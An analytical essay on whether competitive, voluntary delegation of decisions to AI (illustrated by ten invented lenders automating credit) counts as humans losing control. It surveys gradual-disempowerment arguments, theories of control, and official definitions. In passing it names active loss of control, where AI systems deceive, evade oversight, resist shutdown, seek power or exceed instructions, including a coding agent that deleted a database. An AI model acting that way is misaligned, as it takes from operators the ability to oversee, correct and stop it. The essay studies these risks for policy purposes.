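# Whether voluntary delegation to AI under competition counts as humans losing control

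## The question and a worked case

Loss of human control is one of the main dangers that researchers, governments and companies associate with advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the discussion concerns AI systems that act against the people responsible for them by deceiving them, resisting correction or, at the extreme, taking power. Some writers describe a similar outcome in which firms and states hand decisions to AI systems that work as intended, largely because their rivals are doing the same. These handovers add up until people have little say over a market, an army or a government, though nobody chose that result and perhaps nobody wanted it. Some call this a loss of human control, while others see it as the old problem of people failing to act together, now involving AI. The choice of description matters to anyone who has to decide whether a law covers such a case, what remedy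 to try and whom to hold responsible.

### Ten lenders

In this invented example, a country has ten lenders of equal size that offer similar loans to households and small businesses. Loan officers at each lender read applications, sometimes meet applicants, and decide who gets credit. An officer can bend a rule for a shopkeeper with an irregular income but a good reputation in town. Applicants who think a refusal is unfair can ask the officer for the reason and then complain to a manager.

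Then a software company offers all ten an AI system that can make the whole decision. It answers within minutes and costs a fraction of an officer's salary. The managers of each lender expect that if they refuse and the others accept, borrowers will drift towards lenders that answer faster and charge a little less. So all ten accept, and each explains that the others are doing it or are about to. Within a few years, none of them employs loan officers.

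Each lender sets a target for how much to lend and at what default rate, and its system meets that target. No system hides anything, breaks an instruction or pursues an aim of its own, and any lender can switch its system off at any time. Yet hardly anyone can now question or change the way the country grants credit. A refused applicant reaches an employee who can read out the decision but cannot change it. The manager can adjust the target but no longer employs anyone who could judge an application without the system. A board that wanted to bring back its loan officers would have to hire and train them, and meanwhile it would lose customers every week to nine rivals that answer in minutes.

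Because all ten lenders delegated, none gained on the others, and competition passed the savings on to borrowers as slightly lower rates. In private, the managers of all ten would say that they would rather have kept their loan officers, provided that the others kept theirs. It is easy to construct payoffs under which each of their decisions was still sensible. Some borrowers like the quick answer and the lower rate, but the shopkeeper does not.

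Here, *delegation* means handing over a decision, not only a calculation or a draft. A lender delegates if its software approves loans, but not if the software only computes a score for an officer to weigh. *Competitive pressure* is the disadvantage that a firm or state expects to suffer if its rivals delegate and it does not. This expectation can be wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI in warfare, where the sellers of the tools may have exaggerated the threat that leads buyers to purchase them.

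Competitive pressure also separates the ten lenders from a firm that automates too much and then reconsiders. Chin and colleagues recount that the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant, saw quality fall in unusual cases and promised to rehire. Klarna could reverse course on its own, whereas a lender in the example would lose its customers by doing so.

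### Two descriptions of one outcome

It is natural to say that people have lost control of lending. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term this way, counting as loss of control cases where companies and armies depend so heavily on automation that people no longer have meaningful control. It traces this dependence to a series of small, seemingly sensible decisions, each justified by the time or money it saved.

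It is just as natural to call the outcome a *collective-action failure*, in which participants, each acting on its own incentives, reach an outcome that all of them rank below another they could have reached together. The ten lenders missed a better outcome because none of them could count on the other nine. On this description the AI is almost incidental, since much of the story would stay the same if a cheap call centre abroad took its place.

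The two descriptions can both be true. Suppose each boat in a fishing ground takes a little more because the other boats do, and the stock collapses. The collapse is the result and the boats' failure to cooperate is the cause, so an account of the event can include both. Chin and colleagues combine the descriptions in a similar way for humanity as a whole, writing that loss of control at that scale can be a slow accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational.

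Still, the fit depends on whether the lenders' situation counts as "loss of control", and there are several grounds for denying that it does. If control means control of the machines, the lenders never lost it. If the ten could bring back their loan officers by agreeing to do so, they still have that power and are not using it. There may also have been no control to lose, because nobody ran the country's lending before the AI arrived either. It was the sum of thousands of separate decisions by officers who had never met. A version of this objection can be raised about AI in general, that people cannot lose control they never had. So the disagreement is partly about words, but "control" can refer to different powers, and a person can lose one while keeping another.

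### The gradual disempowerment argument

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud put forward the best-known version of the lenders' story on the scale of a whole civilisation. They called it *gradual disempowerment*, meaning that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation step by step. Their argument has six claims, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours restates in plain words in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*.

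The argument makes six claims. First, economies, governments and other large systems now serve human interests, though roughly and with many failures. Second, they do so because people vote, choose what to buy, and supply the labour and thought that the systems cannot run without. An economy that needs workers, for example, has to keep them alive and able to work. Third, a system that relies less on people and more on AI will serve people less well, because it needs them less. Fourth, AI may outcompete people for important positions partly by pursuing its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would, which would make the systems serve people even less well. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to others, as when powerful companies bend a government to their purposes. Sixth, the argument concludes that people could lose their influence gradually and perhaps permanently, and that in the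 extreme case humanity could die out.

These claims describe what follows if AI displaces people, and competition is the reason to expect that it will. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a later version for a machine-learning conference, predicts that decision-makers at every level will come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will displace those who resist. 80,000 Hours describes a possible sequence in which a financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones and a politician wins elections with AI advisers. Both experience this as success, not as a loss of power, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI and the company's share price falls, and officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them.

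Human involvement may eventually go from being useful but too expensive to being a handicap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud agreed with the suggestion that once firms have rebuilt their factories and offices around AI, a person in the process would slow it down and introduce errors that somebody has to correct. A lender that kept one loan officer on principle would have the same problem on a small scale.

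None of the six claims is about an AI system's own aims. The conference version states that the danger exists without any coordinated power-seeking by AI, and the systems in the 80,000 Hours scenario deceive nobody and follow human directions. In the fourth claim, the systems' obedience causes the harm. The argument depends only on the weaker assumption that the targets people set are imperfect measures of what is good for them. For example, a lender that asks for low default rates gets them, but a shopkeeper whom a loan officer would have vouched for is refused a loan, which can happen without any AI system aiming for it.

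*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, disputes how far the argument holds without *misaligned* AI, meaning AI whose behaviour departs from what people intend. If AI stays faithful to its owners, the critique argues, income from capital still flows to humans, and the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies have truthful advisers and strong reasons to avoid ruinous competition. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The likely result is that a few people hold great power. The critique's guess is that a world in which everyone loses power although the AI is aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, given how badly people often decide.

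Much of this critique doesn't affect the example of the ten lenders. It disputes the claim that *everybody* could lose power, but accepts that markets might strip most people of power while a few owners keep theirs, without anyone seizing anything. Its point about numbers does weaken the example, however. Ten lenders that meet year after year are a small group, and small groups sometimes manage to restrain themselves, so real lenders might avoid the failure the example assumes.

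Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological objection that Kulveit and his co-authors allow only for feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also notice what is happening to them and fight over it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America has gone on strike over AI. The conference version offers a partial reply, which is that the pressures reinforce one another because firms that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on shaping policy and opinion. Jedlička concedes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Resistance to machines has been common and has often failed, so history does not settle who is right. But the objection does identify the weakest part of Kulveit and his co-authors' argument, the assumption that people will keep failing to act together.

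That assumption is about collective action, as the argument's defenders say. One of the co-authors commented under Zvi Mowshowitz's review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even AI representatives wholly faithful to their owners would not necessarily solve collective-action problems in people's favour. The co-author gave the example of neighbouring polities in an arms race, whose AI diplomats might just find more sophisticated ways of threatening one another, but was not certain of this. Yet the summary of the conference version describes "a gradual loss of control of our own civilization". The argument's proponents evidently see no conflict between calling the problem a failure of collective action and calling it a loss of control.

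### What depends on the answer

Whether a law or a risk report covers the ten lenders depends on how it defines loss of control. Chin and colleagues find that most writers on AI mean losing control of the AI itself. One definition they quote requires that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous system, which excludes the lenders because their systems never escape a constraint. The case counts under the broader usage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It may also count as *passive* loss of control, a category that some official reports use for reliance on AI without any resistance by the AI. The choice of definition makes a large practical difference, because several AI companies test their models for deception or for changes of behaviour under monitoring, and such tests would find nothing wrong at any of the ten lenders.

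The remedies differ too. If a machine has escaped control, the obvious response is to build a better machine or a better off-switch. The lenders already have working off-switches, but they lack a way to bind all ten at once, such as a statute or an enforceable pact. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, suggests that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A similar rule could require a loan officer to sign every refusal, and no lender would lose its place in the market by complying, because the rule would apply to all of them. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have publicly disagreed about whether better AI could provide part of the remedy.

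The description also affects who gets blamed. People say "we lost control" after an accident, which directs attention to whoever built the machine, while "we failed to cooperate" directs it to the ten lenders or to the regulator who watched. Each lender has a respectable excuse, since its rivals would have taken its customers if it had held back. If all ten excuses are good, nobody is answerable for an outcome that ten boards knowingly produced.

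### The questions in order

A regulator, court or historian judging a real case can ask seven questions. The order matters because the early answers determine what the later questions are about.

1. *Whose control, and over what?* Each lender controls its own system. The ten together may or may not control the country's lending, and the applicants control neither. Moon and Boudreaux offer one way to be exact: find the smallest groups whose agreement settles a decision, and track over time how large they are and how many people they contain.

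2. *Which definition applies?* A statute about systems that evade oversight and a report about excessive reliance can give opposite verdicts on the same facts.

3. *What kind of competition is at work?* In some rivalries a firm gains by delegating whatever the others do. In others it would gladly hold back if it trusted the rest to do the same, and then a credible promise might be enough.

4. *Was the delegation voluntary?* A lender that faced bankruptcy had less of a choice than one that faced a slightly worse year.

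5. *Could people acting together still reverse it?* *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding test for permanent disempowerment. Dependence and temporary delegation do not qualify so long as people keep realistic means of restoring their influence. For the lenders, much turns on whether anyone still knows how to do a loan officer's job. It also matters whether, in the meantime, the lending systems respond to reasons that people would recognise as good ones.

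6. *What would have prevented it?* If flawless AI would have left the outcome as it was, the fault lies elsewhere.

7. *Who answers for it?* The candidates include the lenders, the company that sold them the system and the state that could have set a rule for all ten, and their shares of the blame may be very unequal.

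## Whose control, and over what

The phrase "humans lose control" doesn't specify which humans or what they controlled. Chin and colleagues conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. When firms delegate under competitive pressure, the phrase can be read in three ways, and the answer for the ten lenders is different under each.

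### Three readings

In the narrowest sense, losing control means that a firm can no longer direct, correct or switch off its own AI system. The lenders kept this *individual control*, but some of the system's errors became harder to find. When borrowers stop paying, a lender learns that the system approved bad loans and can correct it. Customers whom the system wrongly refused, however, never appear in the default rate. Loan officers sometimes caught those mistakes, and without the officers, a lender has trouble finding them.

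A firm can also lose control over whether to delegate at all. Any of the ten boards could still vote for loan officers tomorrow, but how much money the lender would lose by doing so now depends on its rivals. That loss was greater for the last lender to decide than for the first. The lenders therefore still have this control, but it is worth less to them than it was. A later section considers whether a choice is voluntary when the alternative is so expensive.

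In the widest sense, people lose *collective control*, the power to decide together on the combined effect of everyone's delegation. "People" here might mean the ten boards, the country's citizens or everyone who borrows. In each case, nobody now decides how the country grants credit, though this is a loss only if somebody did before.

Individual control can also fail without much change to the collective outcome. If one lender's system did not follow its target while the other nine lenders still employed loan officers, that lender would have lost control of its system, but the country's lending would hardly change.

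### Control as feedback

Engineers usually think of control as feedback. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described it as using information about a system's behaviour to steer the system towards a goal. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again.

Chin and colleagues extend this to people and institutions. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attaining them. This excludes goals that would be met anyway, such as having the sun rise, and goals met by luck, such as winning a lottery. Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles.

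Each lender runs such a loop on its default rate. No such loop governs who gets credit across the country, so the country has no control over that. The ten lenders share no target, nobody measures their combined result, and nobody can adjust all ten at once. The country may still control how much they lend, because its central bank can compare inflation with a target and raise or lower interest rates, which makes borrowing more or less expensive. The bank can keep doing this even when software approves every loan.

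A group can be in control without a leader. Chin and colleagues give the example of Bourbaki, a collective of mathematicians formed in France in the 1930s, which set out to restate modern mathematics rigorously and criticised every draft together. The ten lenders all prefer loan officers, but they have never made this a goal that they pursue together.

Chin and colleagues find that humanity as a whole has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. They still count at least one success, the recovery of the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that the layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it began to recover. So collective control does not require a world government. The case is weaker evidence about AI, because a fairly small number of companies made those chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas almost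 any firm can delegate to AI.

### Control as acting for reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), asked what kind of control a person needs to be morally responsible. One of their examples is a learner in a car with dual controls. She steers right because she has decided to, and the car goes right. The instructor also wanted a right turn and would have taken over if she had steered left. The learner has *guidance control* because the turn comes from her own way of deciding, which responds to reasons. She lacks *regulative control*, which would also give her the power to make the car go elsewhere.

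On this account, a way of deciding responds to reasons only if whoever uses it recognises reasons to act differently, in a pattern that other people can understand, and is able to act on at least some of them. A person with a compulsion may recognise an excellent reason to stop and still be unable to act on it.

Each of the ten boards had guidance control when it delegated, because it considered costs and rivals and would have declined if the software had been too expensive or the law had forbidden it. Each also had regulative control over its own decision, since it could have refused and lost business. But no board had regulative control over the country's lending, because the other nine were going to automate however it voted. In that respect each board was like the learner in the car, except that the market has no equivalent of the instructor, who intends the outcome and stands ready to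 enforce it.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote about individual people, so applying their test to ten firms at once is a stretch, but it still describes the problem recognisably. Every board knew that all ten firms would be happier with loan officers, so the group recognised a good reason against the overall outcome but could not respond to it. A standard first developed for autonomous weapons also builds on responsiveness to reasons, and its conditions are tracking and tracing. A later section applies that standard to an economy.

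### Control in reserve

A person can have control without exercising it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), the political philosopher Philip Pettit describes a rider who gives a horse free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider stays in the saddle and can pull on the reins if it turns the wrong way. Pettit uses the example to argue that the horse is not free, but it also illustrates the rider's *standby control*, which is the ability to intervene, with no need to do so while things go well. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) draws on Pettit to make the similar point that one party can have power over another without ever using it.

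Each lender has standby control of its system as long as it would notice a problem and shut the system off. The country may also have standby control of its lending. Suppose the legislature could require a loan officer to review every refusal, would do so if voters complained enough, and could enforce the rule. Then the country would still have collective control after all ten lenders automated, even though nobody was exercising it. The ten boards might have some collective control too, if they could realistically agree among themselves. A later section on reversal covers how long such control lasts once the loan officers have found other work.

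Standby control, the ability to intervene when needed, is easy to claim but hard to verify, because it leaves no trace while things go well. A legislature that has not intervened in lending for thirty years may be satisfied with how lending works, or it may have stopped paying attention. The best evidence of standby control is usually a past occasion when someone intervened and the system changed course in response.

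### Control and influence

People influence an outcome if it would have been different had they acted differently. To control it, they must also be able to push it towards something they want. Pettit makes this distinction in *On the People's Terms* (2012), which argues that voters control a government only if their influence moves it in a direction they accept. A loan officer who approved the shopkeeper's application influenced the country's lending by a tiny amount. Thousands of loan officers together influenced it a great deal, but none of them directed it.

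Much of what Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose is influence in this sense. They separate explicit means of keeping institutions responsive, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, from the implicit influence that people have because institutions need them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and avoid provoking them, and police officers can refuse an order. They consider the implicit kind more significant, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Their nearest example of its weakening is the *rentier state*, which lives on revenue from oil or a similar source, so it depends less on taxes and has less reason to listen to its citizens.

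On the feedback account, most of this implicit influence does not count as control. A taxpayer whose labour gives the government a reason to build schools has not set a target for schooling or compared the results with it. If the government stops needing her, she strictly speaking loses influence rather than control.

But control often depends on influence. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, so the loan officers' union could have stopped lending before the software arrived but could not do so today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general danger as formal authority persisting while effective influence disappears. In its account, people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape a system's objectives, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangement, though they need not supervise every action or understand every component. Refused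 applicants in the ten-lender country have a complaints desk but no effective way to challenge the decision, so for applicants the danger has partly come about.

People can also lose influence while getting richer. Kulveit and his co-authors call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people may keep considerable absolute wealth while their share of economic decisions shrinks. The borrowers who get slightly lower interest rates are a small example. Whether they are better off overall is a separate question from whether they kept control.

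### Who gains when people lose?

People may lose control without AI gaining it. Bales distinguishes power *over* people from power *to* do things. Power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate it always has a loser. Power to do things can grow for everyone at once, as when a researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich and the patients become healthy. Presumably it can also shrink for everyone at once. Chin and colleagues similarly conclude, from their own account, that disruption alone can make people lose control without any AI system gaining it.

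Bales then defines three forms of human disempowerment. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build a decent life for themselves. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its say over the course of civilisation. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, and he sets aside the possibility that a world full of AI becomes too complex for people to shape. He mentions but does not pursue the possibility that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity, even though none aimed to. That possibility is closer to the lenders' case than the rest of his argument, where voluntary handovers are one way AI systems become powerful.

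Bales's categories are still useful for sorting the losses. The lending systems dominate nobody. The shopkeeper is mildly incapacitated, because he cannot get the loan he needs to expand. Bales defines disenfranchisement by the influence of humans of any sort, and even a single dictator's whims would count. The ten boards are made up of humans and they set the targets, so on his definition humanity has kept its say, though this does little for the shopkeeper. Someone who says that humans kept control of lending and someone who says that people lost it may be thinking of different people.

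### The case that nobody had control

Several writers, most of whom were not thinking of AI, support the objection that there was no collective control to lose.

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek used the phrase as an essay title and made the idea central to his work. His best-known illustration, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is the market for tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why it is scarce or that others are doing the same. Nobody directs them, and Hayek thought nobody could, because no single mind could gather the knowledge scattered among them. The ten lenders' country worked this way while it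 still had loan officers.

Ferguson and Hayek did not regard the lack of a designer as a misfortune, but the political theorist Langdon Winner was more pessimistic. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described technological drift, in which the unintended effects of many separate innovations carry a society somewhere it never chose to go. He also described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. A lender does this when it starts to define a good loan as one that its software can score. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) adds competition. Alexander argues that nobody is responsible for arrangements that everyone inside them hates, because each participant responds to incentives that the others create. The participants cannot reach a better arrangement by acting individually, even though an outside observer could see it.

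The computer scientist Edward A. Lee applies this kind of argument to digital technology. In *Are We Losing Control?* he rejects the idea that people design technology from the top down. He thinks it evolves in a Darwinian way, with humans as the source of mutations, so people have much less control over the outcome than they suppose. Writing on the website Rorotoko about one of his books, he says that people who fear losing control of AI will take no comfort from the possibility that they "never really had control". In *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) concludes that even if every deliberate design decision is ethical, that gives little assurance about the overall result, a conclusion that fits the lenders well.

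If these writers are right, the lenders' country has replaced one uncontrolled process, which treated the shopkeeper tolerably, with another that treats him badly. The disempowerment argument starts from the claim that large systems now serve people fairly well, but a system can do that without anyone controlling it, as Hayek would have said markets often do. Evidence that credit used to suit borrowers therefore isn't enough to show that borrowers, or anyone else, controlled it.

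### Partial control

The reply is that people have controlled parts of the total, some of the time, mostly by setting limits. Nobody ran American lending in the 1970s, for example, yet Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex in 1974, extended the ban to race in 1976, and gave rejected applicants the right to know why they were refused. In 1977, after campaigners had shown that banks were avoiding whole neighbourhoods, Congress told banks to help meet the credit needs of the communities where they operated. These laws were late and left most lending decisions alone. Still, people had noticed a pattern that no lender had designed, objected to it, and obtained rules that applied to all lenders. People have sometimes gained similar control over wages, products and public services through strikes, boycotts and elections.

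The sceptics allow for more control than their slogans suggest. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek recommended that those who govern a society act like gardeners, who cannot build a plant but can give it the conditions in which it grows. Alexander lists coordination among the things that have kept competition from destroying everything else people value. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who understands how a system responds, and can reliably nudge it towards the results they want, controls it "imperfectly, but meaningfully". They are answering social theorists who hold that outsiders can only disturb a complex system, never command it.

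The objection defeats the claim that humanity once steered the economy and has now stopped, but not the more modest claim that people had particular tools for influencing the overall outcome and that delegation can weaken those tools. In the lenders' country, a ban on discrimination still binds all ten lenders and may be easier to enforce. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, 2018) argues that, with the right record-keeping rules, investigators can examine a software decision more closely than a human one. A right to reasons is less useful when the employee who gives them cannot judge whether they are good. A boycott achieves little when all ten lenders work the same way, and a strike by loan officers achieves nothing. On these facts, the country has lost some of its collective control but kept the most important part,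 because the legislature can still act.

### How much there was to lose

Critics object that Kulveit and his co-authors offer no measure of how well institutions serve people now, and that calling them "fairly aligned" overstates how well they do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the wishes of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the wishes of the average citizen had almost no independent effect on government policy. If so, most Americans already had little control over policy to lose.

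Gilens and Page's result is less stark than it sounds. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals in Gilens's data, and that when they disagreed the rich won only slightly more often. Such agreement would give ordinary citizens much of what they wanted, but it would not show that they had any control. Kulveit and his co-authors say in a footnote that they do not claim these systems are just or satisfy people completely. Their argument requires only that some mechanisms keep institutions in line with people's wishes and that AI could weaken those mechanisms.

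If people had less control to begin with, they have less to lose, but the loss is harder to prevent, because institutions that already respond poorly to the public are less likely to respond when firms begin to delegate. Some of the loss may also come before AI. The loan officers in the invented country used their judgement until the software arrived, but many lenders in the United States were relying on standard credit scores by the 1990s. A shopkeeper there with an irregular income and a good local reputation may have lost most of the benefit of that reputation long before an AI system took over the decision.

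## How official reports and laws define loss of control

An official judging the ten lenders would probably start from the definition in the relevant report or law. Most drafters of these definitions had in mind an AI system that escapes its operators, and only some left room for one that people rely on too much. Most of the definitions also apply only to general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many kinds of task) or to the most advanced models. Software that can only approve loans would fall outside them, so suppose that the lenders' supplier built its product on a general-purpose model.

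### Passive and active loss

In the International AI Safety Report (2025), 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarized the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. They describe loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the *active* version, the systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the *passive* version, people delegate important decisions and then stop overseeing them. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may trust the systems and have no obligation to check.

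The experts add that competition can lead companies and governments to "delegate more than they would otherwise choose to". This nearly describes the ten lenders, who would all rather have kept their loan officers. But the experts define control as the ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. Every lender can still adjust its system's target or switch the system off, so the lenders fit the account of passive loss better than the general definition. The experts devote the rest of their discussion to active loss and note that passive loss has received particularly little study.

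The second edition, published in February 2026 (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), replaces "no clear path" in the definition with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Unlike the first edition, it also has a footnote limiting the discussion to active loss of control. The footnote describes passive loss as occurring when "broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control through over-reliance on AI", and refers readers to a section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar scenarios.

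The new wording slightly helps the claim that the lenders lost control, because it now clearly covers cases where going back is possible but ruinous. But the footnote excludes the lenders, and that matters more. The section on autonomy is mainly about how AI affects individuals' skills, beliefs and choices. Clare and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it. That is relevant to whether former loan officers would keep their skills, but it explains little about why ten firms would all give up something they wanted to keep.

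In the 2026 discussion of loss of control, Clare and colleagues expect competition to push companies to deploy AI in sensitive places and spend less on safeguards, which gives a system that works against its operators more opportunity to do damage. In the 2025 discussion, unlike the 2026 one, competition could also cause a loss of control without such a system.

The 2026 edition still calls passive loss a loss of control in the footnote. Bengio explains in his foreword that the whole edition has a narrower scope, covering risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That decision about what to cover is not evidence that the experts changed their minds about passive loss, or that the ten lenders kept control.

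Another international group has instead broadened its definition of loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, explicitly includes "passively ceding control". When scientists met again in Singapore in May 2026, they added gradual, systemic change in which AI systems acquire economic, cultural and governmental influence, citing Kulveit and his co-authors. Bengio helped lead this work too, so the two groups probably differ more over the scope of the definition than over substance.

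Assessments may not measure passive loss of control even when a definition includes it. Those that the *Singapore Consensus* recommends mostly measure an AI system's ability to undermine control, for example by evading oversight, persuading people or acquiring money and computing power.

### Laws and a bill

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out steps companies can take to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that companies following the Code must assess and reduce. The Code's definition refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The possible sources it lists include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes.

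The EU Code's definition does not require the loss of control to be permanent or even serious. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding system that deleted a company's database although its user had told it to change nothing. They think this would count as loss of control under the Code but not under the 2025 international report, because the user easily regained control.

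The lenders have not lost control under the EU definition, since each of them can direct its system and shut it down. The Code concerns what people can do to a model, so a lender counts as able to shut its system down even if the behaviour of the nine other lenders makes doing so too expensive.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, requires the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define loss of control further. The ten lenders have no such incident to report, and the duty would fall on the model's developer anyway.

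US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Stix and colleagues reproduce the bill's definition, under which any one of several kinds of behaviour counts as loss of control. These include acting against instructions, breaking operators' rules, exceeding the intended scope, subverting oversight and being unpredictable in a way that harms humanity.

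The bill sets a low bar for how serious the problem must be, but it requires an AI system to misbehave. Read literally, it would cover one lender's system that exceeded its maximum loan size for an afternoon, but not ten systems that followed every rule while the country lost its say over credit.

A loss of control can also be gradual without being passive. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They expect this to happen gradually in most cases, but their definition excludes the lenders, whose systems stay within their limits. Showing that a change was gradual therefore does not establish which kind of loss it was.

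### Sorting cases by severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues found no definition of loss of control that officials could act on, so they sorted cases by degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions, including those in the EU Code and the US Senate bill. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. The researchers plotted these 12 by *severity* (how many people a scenario affects and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard the harm is to stop once it has started).

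Based on the graph, they proposed three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible. It includes human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios.

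Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes because the scenarios contained so little detail about persistence. The graph therefore cannot distinguish a severe harm that is easy to stop from a mild one that is hard to stop, and the case of the ten lenders seems to be the second kind. Cost is also a poor measure of what the lenders' country lost, since borrowers pay slightly lower rates and an economist might even record a gain.

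Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is too uncertain for their method, so the exclusion doesn't mean they deny that it is a loss of control. They list coordination failures among the obstacles that can make a harm hard to interrupt, so a collective-action failure like the lenders' could help a loss of control persist.

### The verdict on the ten lenders

The table applies each definition to the ten lenders, on the assumption that their software runs on a general-purpose model.

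| Definition | Does it cover the ten lenders? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Arguably | Competition led them to delegate more than they wanted, as in passive loss, but each can still switch its system off. |
| Clare and colleagues, February 2026 | Not in the main discussion | No system undermines control. The case fits the footnote on passive loss. |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Arguably | The definition includes passively ceding control, but there must be no clear path to regaining it. |
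| Singapore meeting, May 2026 | Yes, if there is no clear way back | AI systems gradually took over an important economic decision. |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Each lender can direct its system and shut it down. |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | No model has caused death or injury. |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | No system breaks a rule, exceeds its scope or resists its operator. |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No | Every system stays within its authorised limits. |
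| Stix and colleagues | Not assessed | Human disempowerment is outside the scheme. |

These definitions differ most importantly in whether they require an AI system to act against oversight. Under those that do, the ten lenders have not lost control, however badly borrowers fare, because all ten systems follow their instructions. Most of the definitions that exclude this case do so because of that requirement, and no further fact about the lending market could change the result.

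If passive loss counts, the answer depends partly on how hard it must be to regain control. Bringing back loan officers would cost each lender far less if all ten did it together, because they would not lose customers to one another. Whether regaining control is "extremely costly" therefore depends on whether the lenders can act together, which a later section considers.

The definition also depends on what "anyone's control" means. If it means individual control, a system is outside anyone's control only when no person or firm can direct or stop it. The lenders' case would then not meet the definition, although each lender oversees its refusals poorly. The phrase could also mean collective control. The international report's definition covers "one or more" AI systems, and it is reasonable to say that ten systems are outside anyone's control when nobody can decide what they do in combination.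 Neither edition settles which reading is right. Even on the collective reading, the lenders' country would keep control if its legislature could intervene effectively.

The ten lenders' case clearly counts as a loss of control only if passive loss is enough, control is collective, and regaining it would be costly enough. Two officials could agree on every fact about the lending market and still disagree about whether control has been lost, because they read "anyone's control" differently.

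### Narrow or wide?

The main argument for a narrow definition is that people can act on it. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague definition will lead officials to "cry wolf" over minor events, and that the public will then dismiss loss of control as speculation. A legal duty must also fall on someone who can carry it out. The company that supplies the lenders' model can test it for deception and limit its permissions, but it cannot make ten competing lenders cooperate.

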